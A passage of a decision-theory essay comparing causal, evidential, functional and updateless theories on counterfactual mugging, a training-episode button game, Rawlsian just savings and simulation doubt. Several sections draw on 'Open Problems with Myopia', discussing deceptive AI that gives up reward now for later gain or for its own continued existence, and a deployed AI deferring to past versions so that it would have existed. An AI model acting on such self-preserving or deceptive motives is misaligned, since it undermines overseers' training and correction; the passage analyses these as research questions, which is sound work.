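The table shows what each theory recommends if the instances are close copies and the agent in question isn't the first.

| Theory | Predecessor's act unseen | Predecessor's act seen | Other instance only in the heads branch |
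|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Press | Press | Press |
| EDT | Refrain | Press | Press |
| Updateful FDT | Refrain | Press | Press |
| Updateless CDT | Press | Press | Refrain |
| Updateless EDT | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| FDT | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |

Updateless CDT gives the oddest result, because the agent spares a counterpart that never exists but harms a successor that will exist. It spares the counterpart, the agent that would have existed after heads, because the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's rule, so adopting a rule of refraining protects that counterpart. It harms the successor because adopting a rule today can't cause an earlier agent to have followed it. The agent would spare the successor too if it were choosing one rule for the whole series at the start of training, but an agent in the middle of the series can't do that.

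### When Omega asks on both sides of the coin

In the symmetric mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after either result and rewards agents that would have paid after the other, an EDT agent's choice depends on how closely its two responses are linked. Let s₁ be the probability that an agent that has seen tails would have paid after heads, given that it pays now, and s₀ the same probability given that it refuses. For an EDT agent,

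Paying: $10,000s₁ − $100

Refusing: $10,000s₀

so it pays when s₁ − s₀ is greater than 0.01. As in the button game, the threshold is the cost of helping divided by the benefit of being helped.

An EDT agent refuses Nesov's Omega because that Omega offers the prize only if the coin lands one way, and the agent knows it landed the other way. The other instance being counterfactual isn't enough to explain the refusal, since the agent that would have seen heads doesn't exist in the current game either.

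The evidence in the symmetric game depends on the agent responding to heads and tails in the same way. That seems a safe assumption when nothing else differs, just as we'd expect two copies in rooms with differently coloured walls to choose alike. It is less safe if Omega asks for $200 after tails but still only $100 after heads. An agent that has seen tails and feels sure it would have paid $100 after heads can refuse to pay $200 and still expect its $10,000. But a policy of paying both times is worth $9,850 on average, while paying only after heads is worth $4,950. An agent may therefore need to be updateless to get the better result when the amounts differ.

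*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* turns the symmetric game into a threat. Omega tosses a coin, predicts whether the agent would have paid $1 had the coin landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope and does $1 million worth of damage if it predicted that the agent would refuse. The post presents this as a problem for what it calls decision-theoretic consequentialism, in which an agent that has made an observation stops caring about worlds where the observation went differently. An agent that would refuse to pay after either result loses $1 million however the coin lands.

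In the comments, one reader refused to pay on the grounds that his hypothetical other self didn't exist and so nobody would be punished. Another reader pointed out that he would be punished himself, because Omega would have correctly predicted his refusal after the other result. This is a good answer, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to care about the other branch. An EDT agent that cares only about the actual world will pay if paying makes a favourable prediction in the envelope more likely by over one in a million. The game is bad for CDT agents, and for anyone who thinks her answers to heads and tails are unrelated, but an agent can stop caring about unrealised worlds and still come out of it well. (A further reader noted that this Omega is practising extortion, where the earlier one offered a bribe, so someone with a policy of never giving in to threats might treat the two games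 differently.)

### Acting for later episodes without caring about them

In the button game, a myopic EDT agent refrains from pressing because refraining is good evidence that it didn't start its own episode at −10. This protects the next agent, but the −10 that pressing would impose on that agent doesn't enter the calculation. Without the evidence about its own episode, the agent would press however much this harmed its successor.

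*Open Problems with Myopia* treats this restraint as a safety problem. A deceptive AI system can be seen as giving up reward now to get more later, so a system that never does this might seem safe. In the button game, not pressing represents that sacrifice, so the developers want agents that reliably press. But superrational agents may not press, even though each is as myopic as its developers hoped. It is less clear what real systems would be trading in this way. The post suggests it could be their existence, since an agent that failed to deceive might be changed greatly by training or have only a small chance of being deployed.

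A reader thought it very strange for an action to change the reward in another episode, and doubted whether an agent in a later episode was the same agent. One reply was that the example deliberately breaks the usual independence between episodes, because doing so can reveal non-myopic behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. How closely the agents' choices are correlated matters more than whether they are the same agent in any deep sense, which they don't need to be.

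That correlation is also the part of the arrangement most likely to fail. Suppose that, with probability k, the predecessor's reasoning led it to the same choice as this agent's, and that otherwise the two choices were independent. Then p₁ − p₀ equals k, so in the button game the agent should refrain if k is above 0.1. The threshold is this low only because pressing does ten times as much harm as good. If pressing harmed the next agent by 1.5 instead of 10, k would have to be above two thirds.

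Training can lower k by changing the system between episodes. An earlier version may have pressed because it couldn't think about its predecessors, in which case a later version that carefully decides to refrain learns nothing from that decision about what the earlier one did. Two agents can be alike in nearly every way and still reason differently about this one choice, so overall similarity isn't enough.

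It is also risky for an agent to exploit the arrangement by pressing on the assumption that its predecessor refrained, because if the predecessor was equally shrewd, it probably had the same idea. Self-knowledge can also weaken the evidence that pressing provides about the predecessor. An agent that has noticed its own strong inclination to press has already learned most of what it would learn from pressing, so even an EDT agent may see little reason to refrain.

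### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that just rules are those that people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Judging a policy from before a coin toss looks similar. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) makes the comparison with a story in which a poor man asks a rich man for money. He says that before God decided which of them would be rich, he resolved that if he were the rich one, he would give to the other, provided he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. Someone who pays Omega might pay the poor man too, though the post notes that he may not be able to predict anyone's thoughts and may not have made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

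Rawls faced a problem much like the button game when he asked how much each generation should save for the next. The people behind his veil of ignorance know that they all belong to one generation, but not which one, and they want as much as possible for themselves. He concluded that they would have no reason to save. His reasoning, which is also the argument for pressing the button, was that "either earlier generations have saved or they have not", and the people behind the veil can't change that.

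Rawls first avoided the problem by supposing that the parties care about their descendants. *jane english on rawls and duties to future generations* says that the philosopher Jane English was dissatisfied with this solution. She argued that the parties should assume that other generations also follow just savings principles, in which case saving wouldn't be against their interests. Rawls later adopted a similar view, in which the parties choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

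English's argument doesn't obviously answer Rawls's, since still no one can influence what earlier generations saved. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, explains that Rawls's reasoning tacitly assumes CDT. If the parties follow EDT, they can't treat earlier generations' savings as fixed when their own choice is evidence about them, so they have a selfish reason to save. The parties don't need precise probabilities for this, because CDT and EDT still differ for people who judge each option by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities.

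The first generation poses the same problem as the first agent in the button game. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* points out that earlier generations can't improve their own situation by "cooperating" with later ones, so there seems to be no basis for a contract between them. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, tries to answer this objection by having the parties use maximax, choosing the option whose best possible outcome is best. The resulting principle requires continual economic growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

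The button game resembles the choice behind the veil only if everyone knows that all will keep to the chosen principle. Rawls is entitled to assume this, so Mogensen's parties have nearly perfect evidence about earlier generations. A real agent with a button can't assume it and has to estimate how closely its predecessor's reasoning resembled its own.

Rawls's principles also differ from Omega's offer in who gets help, since they protect the worst-off whether or not they would have been generous, while Omega rewards only agents who would have paid. In Astral Codex Ten's *Being John Rawls*, a charity sets a condition like Omega's. It gives poor people a drug that makes them dream they are rich, and supports only those who would have given to its donors if their positions had been reversed. An alcoholic fails this test and gets nothing. A banker declines to contribute because the people the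 charity supports have never actually helped him, which is much the same reason a refuser would give Omega.

The parties behind the veil might not even agree to pay Omega. Rawls has them choose cautiously, by a rule usually stated as maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. A policy of paying loses $100 at worst, while a policy of refusing never loses anything, so parties who follow maximin would refuse.

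*Open Problems with Myopia* makes its own comparison with the veil of ignorance, using a prisoner's dilemma in which there is a 50% chance that the two players' actions will be swapped. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each loses 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1, but the possible swap means that both expect 0.5. Cooperating is therefore better for a selfish player whatever the other tries to do, even by CDT's standards, because neither knows whose action will count as whose. Nesov's agent, however, knows that it is the one who has to pay, just as the rich man knows that he is rich. Rawls can appeal to a sense of justice to explain why people keep to the agreed principles once they know their places, but an agent that wants only money needs some other reason to act as if it didn't know how the coin had landed.

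## Would an agent pay a predecessor in order to have existed?

In the button game, an agent could give something up for its successor. *Open Problems with Myopia* also describes a game in which an agent can give something up for its predecessor, and may exist only because it is the kind of agent that does so. Each agent has two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the environment, so no later agent will exist. DEFERENCE gives it −1 and gives the agent in the previous episode +10.

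The post suggests that an agent in this game may defer, even though it already exists and STOP therefore looks like the obvious choice. Its predecessor may have let the game continue only because it predicted that its successor would defer, in which case an agent inclined to press STOP would never have had the chance. The post describes an agent that defers for this reason as "counterfactually mugged into deferring". In the post's scenario, the predecessor makes its prediction by simulation, so the agent may be inside that simulation as it deliberates. But the post adds that a predecessor could perhaps work out the answer without simulating anyone, and then the agent can be sure that it is real.

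The post doesn't calculate what each agent would gain or lose. The sums below are based on its rewards, and they show that the argument for deferring needs an extra assumption.

### Two episodes

Suppose there are only two episodes and the first agent can predict the second perfectly. The first agent has no predecessor to pay, so it loses 1 and the game continues if it chooses DEFERENCE. If it presses STOP, it gets 1. If it continues, it gets −1 + 10 = 9 if the second agent defers and −1 if the second agent stops. It therefore continues only if it predicts that the second agent will defer.

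The second agent then either exists and gets −1, or never exists. Once it is choosing, it would get +1 by stopping, so deferring leaves it 2 worse off. A CDT agent that knows it is in the second episode presses STOP, because it can't affect what the first agent did. An EDT agent does the same, because it is already certain that it exists and its choice can't be further evidence of that.

To compare the two policies, an updateless agent needs to put a value on never existing. *Open Problems with Myopia* assumes that an agent's utility equals its training reward, and an agent that never runs gets no reward. If that counts as 0, deferring is worth −1 to the second agent and stopping is worth 0, so even an updateless agent would prefer the policy of stopping. Under the post's assumptions, the second agent therefore has no reason to defer if it knows its position and cares only about its own reward.

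It would have a reason if it valued existing for its own sake. Let v be that value, measured on the same scale as reward. The policy of deferring is then worth v − 1 and the policy of stopping is still worth 0, so deferring is better if v is greater than 1. If the first agent's prediction is correct only with probability r, the two policies are worth

Deferring: r(v − 1)

Stopping: (1 − r)(v + 1)

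and deferring is better if v is greater than 1/(2r − 1). At r = 0.9 the agent must value existing at more than 1.25, and at r = 0.75 at more than 2. If the first agent is guessing, no value is high enough.

The second agent would also defer if it cared enough about the first agent. If it cares about both equally, the policy of deferring is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the policy of stopping is worth 1. But an agent with these values doesn't need an unusual decision theory to defer. By pressing DEFERENCE, it gives the first agent 10 and leaves itself 2 worse off, so even a CDT agent will defer if it gives the first agent's reward more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own. For an updateless agent, the threshold is one eighth. The choice of theory therefore matters only for agents that give the first agent's reward between one eighth and one fifth of the weight they give their own.

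Finally, a selfish agent could defer because it doesn't know which agent it is. If both agents defer, one gets 9 and the other gets −1, for an average of 4. If the policy is to stop, the game ends in the first episode and the only agent that ever exists gets 1, so deferring is better. Here too, a CDT agent may agree. If it thinks it is equally likely to be first or second, and is sure that any successor would defer, it also values deferring at 4. Once it learns that it is second, it no longer has this reason to defer, but an agent that follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its position still defers.

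### Longer chains

If every agent defers for N episodes, each agent except the last gets 9 and the last gets −1. The total is 9N − 10, or 80 for ten episodes, compared with 1 if the first agent stops.

The last agent is in the same position as the second agent in the short game, because no later agent exists to pay it. If it is a selfish CDT agent and knows that it is last, it stops. The agent before it can foresee this, expects no payment, and stops too. The same reasoning applies back to the first agent, which takes its 1 and ends the game. So if the agents can count the episodes, a very large total gain depends on whether the last one will accept a loss of 2.

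If the chain has no fixed end, a CDT agent can have a causal reason to defer, because deferring keeps the environment going and so creates a successor that may pay it. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to its successor deferring. Pressing DEFERENCE is worth −1 + 10q and pressing STOP is worth 1, so the agent defers if q is above 0.2. The payment has to count towards the agent's own episode, or a myopic agent would ignore it. No agent in the chain needs to care about counterfactual branches or treat a choice as evidence about the past.

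Expectations about the next agent can be self-fulfilling. Every agent defers if they all expect their successors to defer, but if they all expect their successors to stop, the first agent stops, ending the game. Seeing an agent defer in the middle of a long chain therefore reveals little about its decision theory. An agent must know that it has no successor for the game to test whether it will pay merely to have existed.

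Another way to isolate this motive would be to add a third button, CONTINUE, which keeps the environment going but costs nothing and pays no one. A CDT agent would then always prefer CONTINUE to DEFERENCE, by exactly 1, unless it thought its successor would pay only an agent that had itself paid. In the original game, an agent can keep the environment going only by paying its predecessor, so an agent that wants a successor has to pay for a past benefit even if it sees no point in doing so.

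### Existence as a prize

The second agent's position is more like that of someone who sees the million in transparent Newcomb, although the post calls its game a counterfactual mugging. If the first agent predicts well, the second agent exists because its policy is to defer. It has already benefited from that policy, unlike an agent whom Nesov's Omega asks to pay. So someone who would leave the extra $1,000 in transparent Newcomb, or pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, has a similar reason to defer if she values existing enough. She can do so and still refuse to pay Omega.

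A coin toss would turn the game into a real counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after tails the first agent continues whatever it predicts, and that after heads it asks for nothing but continues only if it predicts that its successor would have deferred after tails. A successor choosing after tails would have existed anyway, so its only reason to defer is to exist after heads. Judged from before the toss, an agent that defers loses 2 half the time and gains an existence worth v half the time, so it should defer if v is greater than 2. Once it has seen tails, it has the usual reason to refuse, which is that deferring would now lose it 2 and gain it nothing.

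*You're in Newcomb's Box*, an older LessWrong post, describes a simpler case where the prize is existence. Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each and lets you take one or both. He then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and used only those he predicted would grow into people who take one box. His predictions were very good but not perfect. Taking both boxes gets you another $100 and has no bad consequences, since Prometheus won't punish you if he was wrong.

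An updateless agent that prefers existing to never having existed will usually give up the $100, because most people who value existing value it at more than that. Several readers refused. One argued that only people who exist can be rewarded or punished, so only a sucker would act on a promise addressed to someone who doesn't exist. The same reader imagined a version in which Prometheus created only people who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and said he would take the million. An updateless agent might take it too, if never existing seemed better to it than the mutilation. This version demands a much larger sacrifice in order to exist, but it doesn't show that an agent should refuse to make any sacrifice.

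The post then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors had children, so if one should take one box in the Prometheus case, the same reasoning may imply that one should have as many children as possible, even by cheating or violence. The author doesn't want anyone to do this and asks readers to refute the argument.

One reply was that a person who exists already knows that her parents had children, whatever she decides. Anyone who takes one box in transparent Newcomb must reject this reasoning, since a person who sees the million also knows that it is there, whatever she decides. A better reply is that natural selection doesn't predict anyone's decisions. It only filtered a person's ancestors, whereas Prometheus examined a blueprint to find out what that particular person would do. Her genes may have affected both her ancestors' fertility and her own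 desires, so the case resembles the smoking lesion. Her ancestors weren't considering an argument about decision theory when they had children, so she can learn little about what they did from her own answer to that argument.

The reply depends on how much life has changed. One reader imagined a planet where conditions have stayed the same for very many generations and no generation can leave a message for the next. People there might have good reason to think that their ancestors reasoned the same way and reached the same answer.

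### A choice inherited from one's father

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a case of shared deliberation of this kind, which he calls Procreation, to object to Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT too, he has to suppose that it gave his father the same recommendation it gives him. If it recommended having no child, he would probably not exist. So FDT recommends that he have a child, and he is miserable as a result. A man with the same father who followed causal decision theory (CDT) would have no child and a much better life.

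*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that the father's choice matched the son's. For the FDT agent, having a child is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and having none is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The CDT agent treats his existence as certain, so he compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and has no child.

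The post answers that the two men face different problems. The father shares the FDT agent's way of deciding but not the CDT agent's, so only the FDT agent risks not existing. For a fair comparison, the post proposes Procreation\*, in which each man's father used the same decision procedure as his son. In this version, FDT agents live miserably, while CDT agents almost never exist.

This hardly settles which theory is right. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a later reply in the same dispute, repeats the familiar point that being rational won't always benefit people in a world rigged against the rational. CDT's defenders can say this about Procreation\* too. A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* also objected that the man in the story already exists. The $99,000 and $10,000 figures factor in a chance of not existing, but anyone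 making the decision is sure that he exists.

The author replied that the decision procedure runs twice, in the father and then in the son, if its output is "have a child", and only once, in the father, if its output is "don't". If we insist that the son exists and decides exactly as his father did, he is bound to have a child and there is nothing left to decide. This is a fair description of how the number of instances depends on the output, but it doesn't explain why a son who cares about his own happiness should want there to be two instances rather than one.

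Readers of Schwarz's post noticed a further difficulty with Procreation. The son has a child in order to have existed himself. If his father had the same reason, the father's existence must have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the family. An ancestor whose own existence wasn't at stake would have had no reason to make himself miserable, and the line would have ended with him. Schwarz answers that he only said the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. The son may be mistaken, so the case is at least possible. But the more carefully he thinks about why his father had a child, the less sure he should be that they reasoned alike.

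The STOP and DEFERENCE game avoids this regress. Its first agent has a selfish reason to continue, because a successor that defers will give it 10. In Procreation, a child brings its parent only misery, so no one has a reason to start the chain. Someone could therefore reject FDT's advice to the son because they find the story incoherent, and still think the second agent should defer.

### Updating on one's own existence

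People who refuse to pay in these cases usually start from the fact that they exist. One LessWrong contributor has argued that this fact is dangerous to update on when one's choice can affect whether one is there to make it. In the contributor's example, Omega wakes a woman after many years and hands her a button that does nothing except cause her severe pain. Omega explains that humanity has either flourished or died out. If it flourished, Omega would have given her the button only after predicting that she would press it, and if it died out, only after predicting that she wouldn't. Otherwise she would have woken up without a button.

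Say that the two fates were equally likely, that Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time, that the flourishing of humanity is worth 1,000 and that the pain costs 1. If the woman conditions on having the button and treats her choice as evidence, her two options are worth

Pressing: 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989

Refraining: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

so she presses, as though she could save humanity by hurting herself. From the earlier point of view, humanity has an even chance whatever her policy is, and she will get the button half the time. A policy of pressing is worth 500 − 0.5 = 499.5 and a policy of refraining is worth 500. The updateless agent refrains, which is surely right.

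This is a powerful example against an EDT agent that updates. It doesn't count against all updating, because a CDT agent can update on having the button and still refrain, knowing that pressing can't cause humanity to have flourished. An updating EDT agent could reply, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* does about Beauty's bets, that once the woman has the button, pressing is the better option by her own beliefs. That is harder to accept here than it was for Beauty, because the woman's choice makes no difference to humanity and the pain is certain.

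The same contributor used a version of the mugging in which no one ever had a chance to commit. The coin was tossed a million years ago, and if it had landed the other way, Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone who has seen a blue sky has always had evidence of how the coin landed, so there was never a time when an agent would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. The contributor first took this as a reason to refuse but later decided that one should pay. If the sky had turned green, the people who live under a blue one would never have existed, yet Omega would still have based the reward on what they would have decided. If merely possible people reason "we are conscious, so we exist" and refuse to pay, the people who are real don't get the reward.

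This shows that the reasoning of people who never exist can matter if someone predicts it. It gives existing people a reason to pay only if they care about what would have happened under a green sky, or if they think they should choose as though they didn't know which sky is real. Someone who refuses to pay can accept the point about prediction but deny that either condition is true of them.

Someone might try to keep updating by treating it as a kind of indifference, where the agent gives a utility of 0 to each world in which it never gets to choose, instead of ruling those worlds out. This doesn't help the woman with the button, who still presses because the worlds in which she doesn't get the button no longer count. Adding the same amount to every utility also normally makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, since every option improves equally, but it can change this agent's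 choice if never existing stays fixed at 0. The second agent in the two-episode game gets −1 for deferring and +1 for stopping, so it prefers a policy that leads to its never existing. If 100 is added to both rewards, deferring is worth 99, so the agent prefers the policy of deferring to never existing.

### Whether non-existence can be worse for anyone

The size of v therefore depends on the agent's values, and no decision theory can determine it. One argument that v must be zero is that if the second agent had never existed, its nonexistence would have been bad for no one. On this view, an agent that defers gives something up for an existence it could never have missed.

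However, an agent can prefer to have existed without believing that it would have been worse off otherwise. To maximise expected utility, it only needs to rank possible worlds, and it may rank a world that contains it above one that doesn't. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, the author says that he scores the universe higher for having him in it. Someone with this preference who judges policies in advance has a reason to give up $100 for Prometheus, but it isn't a mistake to lack the preference.

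In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick considers the related question of whether there is any reason to create happy people. He defends the Procreation Asymmetry, which holds that people have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably be too bad to be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life merely because it would be good. The asymmetry concerns what people owe to those they might create, so it bears more directly on the first agent's choice than on whether the second agent should defer. If ending up with −1 made the second agent's life not worth living, the first agent would have a strong moral reason to press STOP, even though it would gain 8 by continuing. If the second agent's life would be worth living, the first agent could still press STOP without failing in any duty to the second.

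People can also easily confuse the wish to have existed with the wish to go on existing. Most people fear death, but taking both of Omega's boxes kills no one, and the second agent doesn't undo its own past by pressing STOP. A person who imagines herself vanishing if she refuses will feel a strong pull to pay, but that feeling shouldn't count as evidence that she highly values having existed.

*Open Problems with Myopia* applies its game to an AI system that finds itself deployed and wonders whether it would exist if it did not defer to past versions of itself. The post suggests that such a system might defer to their values at least partly, if it lost little by doing so. If partial deference lowers its payoff by only 0.01 and the earlier versions could predict that deference reliably, an updateless system would need to value having existed at only slightly more than 0.01 to defer. But a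 system that cared only about its own reward, and counted never running as 0, would refuse even that small loss.

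## Can doubt about being a simulation make a causal reasoner pay?

A CDT agent refuses Omega because paying after tails only causes it to lose $100. This assumes that the agent being asked really did lose the toss. But Omega might make its prediction by running a copy of the agent. After heads, it would tell the copy that the coin landed tails, ask it for $100 and watch what it did. The copy would hear the same thing the real agent hears after tails, so an agent that hears the request can't tell which of the two it is. If it is the copy, its payment causes the real agent to receive $10,000.

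The statistician Radford Neal made a similar point about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. If they are right, a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, so someone facing the boxes can't know that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to put the million in the box or leave it out.

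Let q be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money as much as it would about its own. A copy's $100 isn't real, so only the real agent loses anything by paying. For a CDT agent, paying is therefore worth

$10,000q − $100(1 − q),

which is positive if q is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. At q = 1/2 it comes to $4,950, the value of the paying policy before the toss. Yet this agent hasn't set aside anything it has observed, and it isn't paying for the sake of a merely possible counterpart. If it is the copy, the coin really did land heads and the person who gets the $10,000 really exists.

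Unlike Nesov's Omega, which never lies, this one tells the copy that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. A CDT agent that can trust the report knows it isn't the copy and refuses as before. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where the person choosing is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Someone who might be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal thinks that anyone who insists on this knowledge as a condition of the problem should conclude that near-perfect prediction is impossible, and that anyone who drops the condition should take one box, even by CDT's standards. Similarly, a person can refuse to pay in Nesov's original problem and still pay an Omega that might be simulating her.

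### How many copies there are

How much an agent should expect to gain depends on how it divides its credence among the instances it might be. Suppose Omega runs the copy before tossing the coin, so that there is a copy whichever way the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, only the copy ever hears the request. If it lands tails, both the copy and the real agent hear it, but the copy's answer makes no difference because Omega awards no prize.

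This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one awakening after heads and two after tails. "Thirders" give each of the three possible awakenings equal credence. "Halfers" give heads and tails equal credence and divide the credence for tails between its two awakenings.

| What the agent might be | Thirder credence | Halfer credence | What paying causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | Real agent gains $10,000 |
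| Copy after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | Nothing |
| Real agent after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | Real agent loses $100 |

A thirder CDT agent values paying at $3,300 and a halfer CDT agent values it at $4,975, so both pay. If the prize were only $80, a policy of paying would have an expected loss of $10 before the toss. The thirder would refuse, because it would expect to lose about $6.67 by paying. The halfer would still pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $80 − 0.25 × $100 = $15.

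For EDT agents the advantage is reversed. An EDT agent assumes that every instance will choose as it does, so after tails it counts the $100 loss whether it is the copy or the real agent. With a prize of $150, paying gains $25 on average, so an EDT halfer pays. An EDT thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3, expects to lose about $16.67 by paying, and refuses. The same combination of thirding and EDT caused Beauty's sure loss.

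Thirding fits well with CDT across a whole class of problems. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from a 1997 theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The theorem covers problems in which the agent's choice matters elsewhere only through exact copies of the agent. If the agent gives each situation a credence proportional to the expected number of instances in it, which is a general form of thirding, then a CDT agent can always follow the policy with the highest *ex ante* value without wanting to deviate.

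A policy that a CDT agent has no wish to deviate from, given that it expects to follow it, is called ratifiable. Bad policies can be ratifiable too. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If Nesov's Omega does this after heads, a thirder has a credence of 3/4 that it is a copy. Its payment changes the prediction only if the other two copies disagree. If every instance pays with probability p, paying is therefore worth

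(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $10,000 − (1/4) × $100.

This is zero when p is about 0.9983, which is the best policy before the toss because refusing occasionally saves some money and almost never changes the majority. But if the agent expects every other instance to refuse, it refuses too, since a single payment can't change the majority. Always refusing is also ratifiable, although it is worth about $4,950 less. Paying with a probability of about 0.0017 is ratifiable too, even though it is the worst policy available. Doubt about being a copy can therefore lead a CDT agent to pay this Omega, but doesn't ensure that it will.

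### When nobody runs a copy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends to problems without exact copies. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who faces the choice twice with no memory of the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

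1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora isn't simulating anyone, but she behaves exactly as she would if she ran three copies of Dorothea on each occasion, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six copies besides herself, and assign a credence of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. The *ex ante* best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is then ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy she could choose.

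An exact model of this kind exists only if the other party's probabilities can be written as polynomials in the agent's own probabilities with no negative coefficients. If the dependence is merely continuous, Cooper and colleagues use a series of increasingly accurate simulation models, and some series of ratifiable policies then approaches the *ex ante* best policies. If the dependence is differentiable, they can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow, and the *ex ante* best policies are again ratifiable.

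Their most general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, gives a weight to each thing that depends on the agent's policy and treats the agent as possibly being that thing, without using simulations. If Nesov's Omega has an accuracy of r and its forecast gets the same weight as one copy of the agent, the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being the forecast. If it is the forecast, deciding to pay raises the chance of the reward by 2r − 1. Paying is therefore worth $5,000(2r − 1) − $50, so the agent pays if r is above 0.505, the same threshold as before the toss.

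That credence is hard to take literally. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does. But a forecast can be useful without resembling the agent's thinking. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers where someone predicts choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists or bowling scores. If Omega were that accurate, a payer's expected gain would be $3,950 and a refuser's would be $1,000. To pay on causal grounds, a resident would need to think she might be the forecast itself, even if it was calculated from her bowling scores.

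The credence isn't unique either. Doubling the forecast's weight raises the credence from 1/2 to 2/3, but it also halves the effect of paying on the forecast, so the threshold for r stays the same. The method shows that some set of beliefs lets a CDT agent choose the best policy, but it gives an agent that already doubts it is a forecast no independent reason to adopt those beliefs.

The method can also fail mathematically. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence can jump, there is a problem in which no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the best policy ratifiable. A reasonable rule, in their sense, gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to situations that have no chance of arising. Their positive results don't cover an Omega that rewards only agents certain to pay, because its response would jump.

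The instances must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and the simulation always make the same random choice, the agent does best to take neither box. Yet a CDT agent that thinks it may be the real agent always has a reason to take whichever box the simulation is less likely to have taken.

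### Whether the agent could be the copy

Neal argues that very accurate predictions of people require simulating their thoughts. A choice might depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation, and no list of personal traits would reveal this in advance. The simulation also has to include the person's surroundings, because if it left out something the real person could see, she could tell from seeing it that she wasn't in the simulation.

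Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every person this closely, partly because quantum physics rules out perfect copying. An AI system running on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, since one could run an exact copy in the same artificial surroundings. But Neal warns that the right choice for such a system may differ from the right choice for a person. It is unclear whether two identical runs would create two conscious beings or one.

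Some people think that a simulation would have no experiences. They can infer from their own experiences that they are not Omega's copy, so the causal argument for paying fails. Neal says that a predictor that uses such simulations should be treated like one that relies on traits, and that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Someone who thinks a simulation would be conscious may still not have to assign any particular credence to being one. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes the claim "I am not a simulation" from the claim that one's experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. A person can assess whether simulations could have such experiences without asking which observer she is. If she has good evidence that they couldn't, she can be certain that she isn't simulated. But lacking this evidence doesn't mean she must set her credence by counting how many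 observers like her are simulations. This problem is less pressing because Omega's prize is high enough that a credence of 1% would justify paying. But an agent with no definite credence can't calculate the expected value of paying.

Other problems rule out this kind of doubt. *Can you control the past?* argues that examples such as deterministic twins show that CDT is wrong, and that uncertainty about who one is can't fix it. Suppose that twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear different shoes, one red and one blue. Each can see which twin she is, and if she gives no credence to being the other, CDT recommends defecting. Cooper and colleagues use this case to explain why they let an agent give credence to situations in which it would see different things. The twin in red shoes may then have to reason as if she might be the one in blue.

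### Whether the copy would care

The copy never receives the $10,000, and Omega will presumably switch it off after it answers. If the copy cares only about itself, its choice doesn't affect anything it cares about. An agent that cares only about itself should therefore decide as if it were real, and a CDT agent will then refuse to pay.

Neal finds this indifference unrealistic, because the copy thinks almost exactly as the real person does and is never sure that it isn't that person. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her future self. But a person's future self will develop out of her present self, while the real person won't develop out of the copy, so a copy could reasonably care about its own future self and not about the real person.

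If q is 1/2, the copy needs to give the real agent's dollars only about 1% of the weight that the real agent gives them. A myopic agent might not care even that much, because the reward goes to someone outside its episode. Similarly, a simulated successor in the DEFERENCE game would need to care whether the real one came to exist.

### Not knowing one's place in a series

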